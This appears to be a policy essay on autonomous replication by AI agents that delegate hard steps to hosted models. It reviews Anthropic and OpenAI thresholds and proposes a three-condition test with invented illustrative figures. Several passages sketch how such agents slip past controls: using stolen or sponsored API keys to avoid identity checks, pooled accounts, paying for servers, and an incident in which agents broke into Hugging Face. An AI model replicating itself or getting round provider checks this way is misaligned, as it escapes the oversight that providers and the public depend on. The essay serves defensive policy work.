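Companies already share some information about misuse. Ukraine's computer emergency team reported PROMPTSTEAL under another name, and the security firm ESET found PROMPTSPY before Google analysed it and acted against its operators. Google also publishes technical details that help other organisations identify the malware it finds. In these cases, investigators had a copy of the malicious program, so they could describe it precisely without revealing anything about innocent customers.

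Sharing suspicions about harmless-looking requests would be much harder, because a company that told its competitors about every customer who repeatedly installed agent software would expose many legitimate businesses. Sharing narrower details of confirmed cases, such as the payment wallets and internet addresses involved, would be more practical. Google's report suggests that providers could also look for network signals from the services that pool accounts. That could reveal a group of connected customers without anyone judging the content of their requests, although some of these services also have lawful users.

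The most useful evidence may come from a machine that has been running a copy. Its files could contain the harness, the written goal and keys for several providers, which together would show what the separate requests were for. Every company named in those files could then close the accounts and look for similar ones. This can happen quickly only if the cloud company or machine owner who finds the copy knows whom to tell.

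## Where capability thresholds should be set and how to test them

AI companies use capability thresholds to act before a model's release, rather than only closing accounts after someone finds a copy of an agent. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, required stronger safeguards once a model reached a threshold.

### What a threshold on one model assumes

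When a company tests a single model, it assumes that the model's score limits what an agent built on it can do, that the score stays roughly valid after release, and that the company itself can reduce the risk. These assumptions are weaker when the agent can delegate tasks to stronger hosted models.

Suppose a developer will withhold a small model's weights if an agent built on it has at least a 20 percent chance of completing the ten-step replication sequence. In January tests, the agent succeeds 0.7 percent of the time alone and about 4 percent of the time with the best hosted model on sale, which completes each hard step 25 percent of the time. The developer therefore releases the weights. In June, another company starts selling a hosted model that completes each hard step 60 percent of the time, which raises the agent's success rate to 24 percent. The small model has not changed, but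 the agent now exceeds the threshold and nobody can recall the weights.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) partly allows for this. OpenAI treats any one-time test as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use, tests with the best available harnesses, and reassesses its tests when there are new ways to draw out a model's abilities. One of its cybersecurity thresholds refers to a "tool-augmented model", and a hosted model is a tool that an agent can call. But OpenAI's examples of what calls for a new test all concern its own products, such as a new frontier model or the release of a model's weights, and don't include a stronger model from another company.

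### How Anthropic and OpenAI treat replication

Both companies once gave replication more weight than they do now. Anthropic at first treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Version 2.0, from October 2024, replaced this trigger with a "checkpoint", which called for more testing and faster preparation but did not automatically require the stronger safeguards. Anthropic explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and had since concluded that the level of replication skill it first considered did not justify the stronger safeguards.

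By May 2025 Anthropic's checkpoint was the ability to do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take two to eight hours. Anthropic mentioned replication only as an example of another ability that might deserve similar attention. The checkpoint is at best a rough guide to an agent's ability to replicate, which also involves getting money and passing identity checks.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a complete rewrite dated February, has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, high-stakes sabotage and automated research, but none for replication. Version 3.4, in force since July, also has no replication threshold, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December.

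The closest remaining threshold covers misaligned AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. Anthropic expects it to apply first to systems used inside major AI companies. A small downloaded model that rents servers would not fit that description. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also rates catastrophic harm from misaligned models as more likely to come from use inside the company than from customers' use.

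In April 2025, OpenAI split its older Model Autonomy category into three. Self-improvement became a Tracked Category, with thresholds that can block a release until safeguards are in place. Long-range autonomy and "autonomous replication and adaptation" became Research Categories. OpenAI promises to work on threat models and tests for these but sets no thresholds. Air and colleagues note that a model's ability to replicate therefore no longer delays its release.

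To become one of OpenAI's Tracked Categories, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, and new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and its harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI judged that its threat models for replication were not mature enough for it to qualify. The newsletter writer thezvi called this clearly untrue in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, pointing out that RepliBench had appeared the same week and showed models close to replicating autonomously.

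That objection is strong on whether replication can be measured, and Air and colleagues' later experiment strengthens it. It is weaker on the other criteria. OpenAI counts harm as severe when it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs hundreds of billions of dollars, and no experiment has shown that replicating agents would do either. Whether the harm can be remedied depends on whether the copies need a provider that can cut them off.

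OpenAI's definition also excludes agents that use abilities from a Tracked Category. An agent that spreads by breaking into machines would largely fall under cybersecurity, where thresholds do apply. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach its highest cybersecurity level. An agent that pays for its servers is not covered by those cybersecurity thresholds, and its requests also look the most ordinary to a provider.

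These rules may change. In May, OpenAI (2026) responded to Californian and European law by publishing a separate governance framework that covers loss of control, but described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. In August, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to revise the Preparedness Framework, without mentioning replication.

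### How fast replication skills have risen

While the companies were removing these thresholds, scores on replication tests were rising quickly. The top scores on 11 of AISI's RepliBench evaluations rose from under 5 percent in early 2023 to over 60 percent by summer 2025.

More recent figures come from a different test, so they do not extend AISI's trend. Air and colleagues tested the whole replication sequence against an easy target. The success rate of Anthropic's Opus models rose from 6 percent for the May 2025 release to 81 percent for the February 2026 release. Most of that rise, from 16 to 81 percent, came between two releases three months apart. If a developer tested for replication only once or twice a year, its models could go from well below a threshold to far above it between tests.

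Both sets of figures describe single models, so neither trend shows how close agents that delegate are to any threshold.

### Three measurements instead of one

A better test would measure the same agent under three conditions. This is a proposal, and the numbers used to illustrate it are invented.

1. The agent works alone, with its own model, its harness and ordinary tools.
2. The agent can also call a hosted model that never refuses, up to a fixed budget, such as $50 per attempt.
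3. The agent has the same budget but must use hosted models as companies actually sell them, with their account checks, refusals and monitoring.

Let *a* be the agent's success rate alone, *h* its rate with full help, and *r* its rate with real access. Delegation could add at most *h* − *a*. The account checks and safeguards currently prevent *h* − *r* of that, leaving a gain of *r* − *a*.

The budget must be the same in the second and third conditions, or a difference in spending could be mistaken for an effect of the safeguards. Testers should also let the agent delegate any share of the work. If they allowed only occasional questions, they would miss an agent that performs best by handing over everything.

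The second measurement is easiest for the provider. OpenAI already runs its dangerous-capability tests on versions of its models that almost never refuse. An outside developer of a small model cannot get such a version without the provider's help, so a government body such as AISI might have to run the test for both.

The third measurement is harder to run safely because the agent needs the internet to open accounts. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI isolated its riskier research workloads more strictly from the internet. Testers could pass the agent's traffic through a relay that reaches only the chosen providers and a set of rented test machines. They would need the providers' permission, but the staff who monitor accounts should not know which are part of the test.

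This measurement should also last longer than a single attempt, because a provider that acts too late to stop the first copy can still stop later ones. Testers could run all three conditions for a week and count an agent as successful if it ends with, say, five working copies.

### What the differences tell a decision-maker

Suppose a government is concerned about any agent that succeeds more than 20 percent of the time, and testers report these results:

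| Agent | Alone (*a*) | Full help (*h*) | Real access (*r*) | Delegation could add | Safeguards prevent | Help that gets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 2% | 5% | 4% | 3 points | 1 point | 2 points |
| X | 2% | 50% | 6% | 48 points | 44 points | 4 points |
| Y | 2% | 50% | 45% | 48 points | 5 points | 43 points |
| Z | 40% | 55% | 45% | 15 points | 10 points | 5 points |

Testing each agent alone would flag only Z, even though W, X and Y need different responses. W is too poor at delegating to benefit from a hosted model, so it only needs a later retest. X is under control only because the hosted model's safeguards work, so the government should want to know at once if a provider weakens them. Y is already dangerous, and the quickest remedy is to fix the hosted service. Z can manage without a hosted model, so better account checks would achieve little. The decision that mattered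 for Z was whether to release the weights of its own model.

Testers could also repeat the third measurement after giving agent X a working key. If its success rate rises from 6 to 40 percent, the account checks were providing most of the protection, and anyone willing to give the agent a key could bypass them. If the rate stays near 6 percent, the refusals and monitoring were keeping it low.

Small differences take many more runs to detect than large ones. With 50 runs per condition, the five-point difference between Y's full help and real access would have a margin of error of about 20 points either way. Narrowing that margin to five points would take about 760 runs per condition, which at $50 a run would cost up to $38,000 in model fees per condition. The 44-point difference for X would be obvious with 50 runs per condition. Air and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments, so a test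 on this scale is practical.

### Testing again when hosted models change

Jones and colleagues recommend testing models in combination repeatedly, because each important release makes earlier results out of date. They regard their own results as a lower bound, since an adversary could train the weak model specifically to exploit the strong one.

Testing every combination would soon become unmanageable, since twenty small models and ten hosted ones make 200 pairs. A provider could instead keep a fixed panel of, say, five agents and test each new hosted model with all of them before release. At 50 runs per agent and $50 a run, the second measurement would cost up to $12,500. The panel should include agents with different strengths, because weak models differ widely in how much they gain from the same strong one.

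Such a panel would measure a hosted model's marginal risk, the risk it adds to what is already available. If the panel's best agent succeeds 24 percent of the time with existing models and 54 percent with the new one, the release adds 30 percentage points. Jones and colleagues warn that this added risk could be large even for a perfectly aligned model, which would look harmless in a test of whether it refuses dangerous requests.

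Anthropic's own reasoning gives a reason to test models together. When it rewrote its policy, it argued that what matters to society "is the risk to the ecosystem as a whole". It made this argument mainly to explain why it would no longer promise to take certain precautions regardless of what competitors did. The test results could naturally go in the public risk report that Anthropic's policy requires every three to six months.

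### Three places for a threshold

A threshold can trigger action on an open-weight model, on a hosted model's safeguards or on the account system.

| Place | Who can act | How fast | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model | The developer | Immediately before release, hardly at all afterwards | Withholding is, release is not |
| Hosted model's safeguards | The provider | Hours to weeks | Yes, but the agent keeps the answers it already has |
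| Account system | The provider, resellers and governments | Minutes for a known account, months or years for a new law | Yes, though a wrongly closed account harms a customer |

Developers cannot recall a model's weights after releasing them, so the threshold for open-weight models needs the widest safety margin. Developers should test these models after fine-tuning (further training), as OpenAI advises for any model whose weights will become public. A good harness can also raise a model's score later, so a score of 15 percent is not safely below a threshold of 20 percent.

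The threshold should apply to *a*, the agent's score without hosted models. If it applied to *h*, the score with them, a small model's score would rise whenever any company released a better hosted model, and eventually every small model would exceed the threshold. Even a replica with only a harness and an API key would exceed it, since it delegates everything to the hosted model. Restricting small models for this reason would punish their developers for a danger that lies in the hosted service.

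For a hosted model, *h* and *r* are more useful. If *h* − *a* is large for any agent on the panel, the provider could have to show that its safeguards keep *r* below the threshold before it sells the model widely. If *r* rises in a later test, the provider can tighten its filters or withdraw the model.

Companies can move quickly on models they run. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause a training or testing run if they cannot rule out a serious security breach within 30 minutes of an alert. It also stopped one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November so that its safety measures could keep up. Such a pause stops *h* from rising through that company's models, but agents can still use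 the ones already on sale.

OpenAI's 30-minute rule covers its internal work. Customers' traffic would be harder to judge because so many of the requests are ordinary. OpenAI estimates that its internal monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it monitors. A provider that monitored every customer this closely would probably have to raise its prices, which is a reason to reserve such monitoring for models with a large *h* − *a*.

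A provider could use the same figure to decide how much identification to require for each model. Anyone with a bank card could use a model that adds little to any agent on the panel, while a model that adds 48 points might require a verified account. Most customers would then keep their privacy, and the provider could relax the rule if it proved unnecessary. But an agent can get around identification by using a key from a sponsor or a thief, so this threshold cannot replace the one on safeguards.

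### What happens when open-weight models catch up

Restricting access to hosted models works only while open-weight models lag behind them. Once an agent can download a model that does the hard steps, closing its account has little effect. In hacking, the lag is roughly four to seven months. Many customers already find open models good enough. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* cites data from OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, showing that open models accounted for about a third of its use in late 2025.

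OpenAI's policy allows for this objection by reserving the right to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly, remain more protective than the other developer, and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. A sufficiently capable open-weight model could be such a system, so its release might lead to weaker safeguards on hosted models too.

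One reply is that a delay is valuable if defenders use it. If they fix 10 percent of the remaining vulnerable machines each month, a five-month delay would protect about 41 percent of the machines that were vulnerable at the start before an open-weight agent could attack them with the same skill. The delay is longer for agents that cannot run the largest open-weight models themselves. Access rules could also apply to companies that host those models for them.

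The three measurements would show when the delay has ended. As small open-weight models improve, *a* rises towards *h*, and an agent like X comes to resemble Z. At that point the risk of replication would no longer justify a provider's strict identity checks, though the provider might still need them for other reasons.

The other reply is that hosted access leaves a record with the provider, while running a downloaded model on the agent's own machine does not. The provider may have the requests, payment details and times of use, which investigators can compare with files from a captured copy of the agent. But the record helps only if the provider keeps it long enough for someone to connect the requests. In April, Anthropic (2026) said it had finished an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards.
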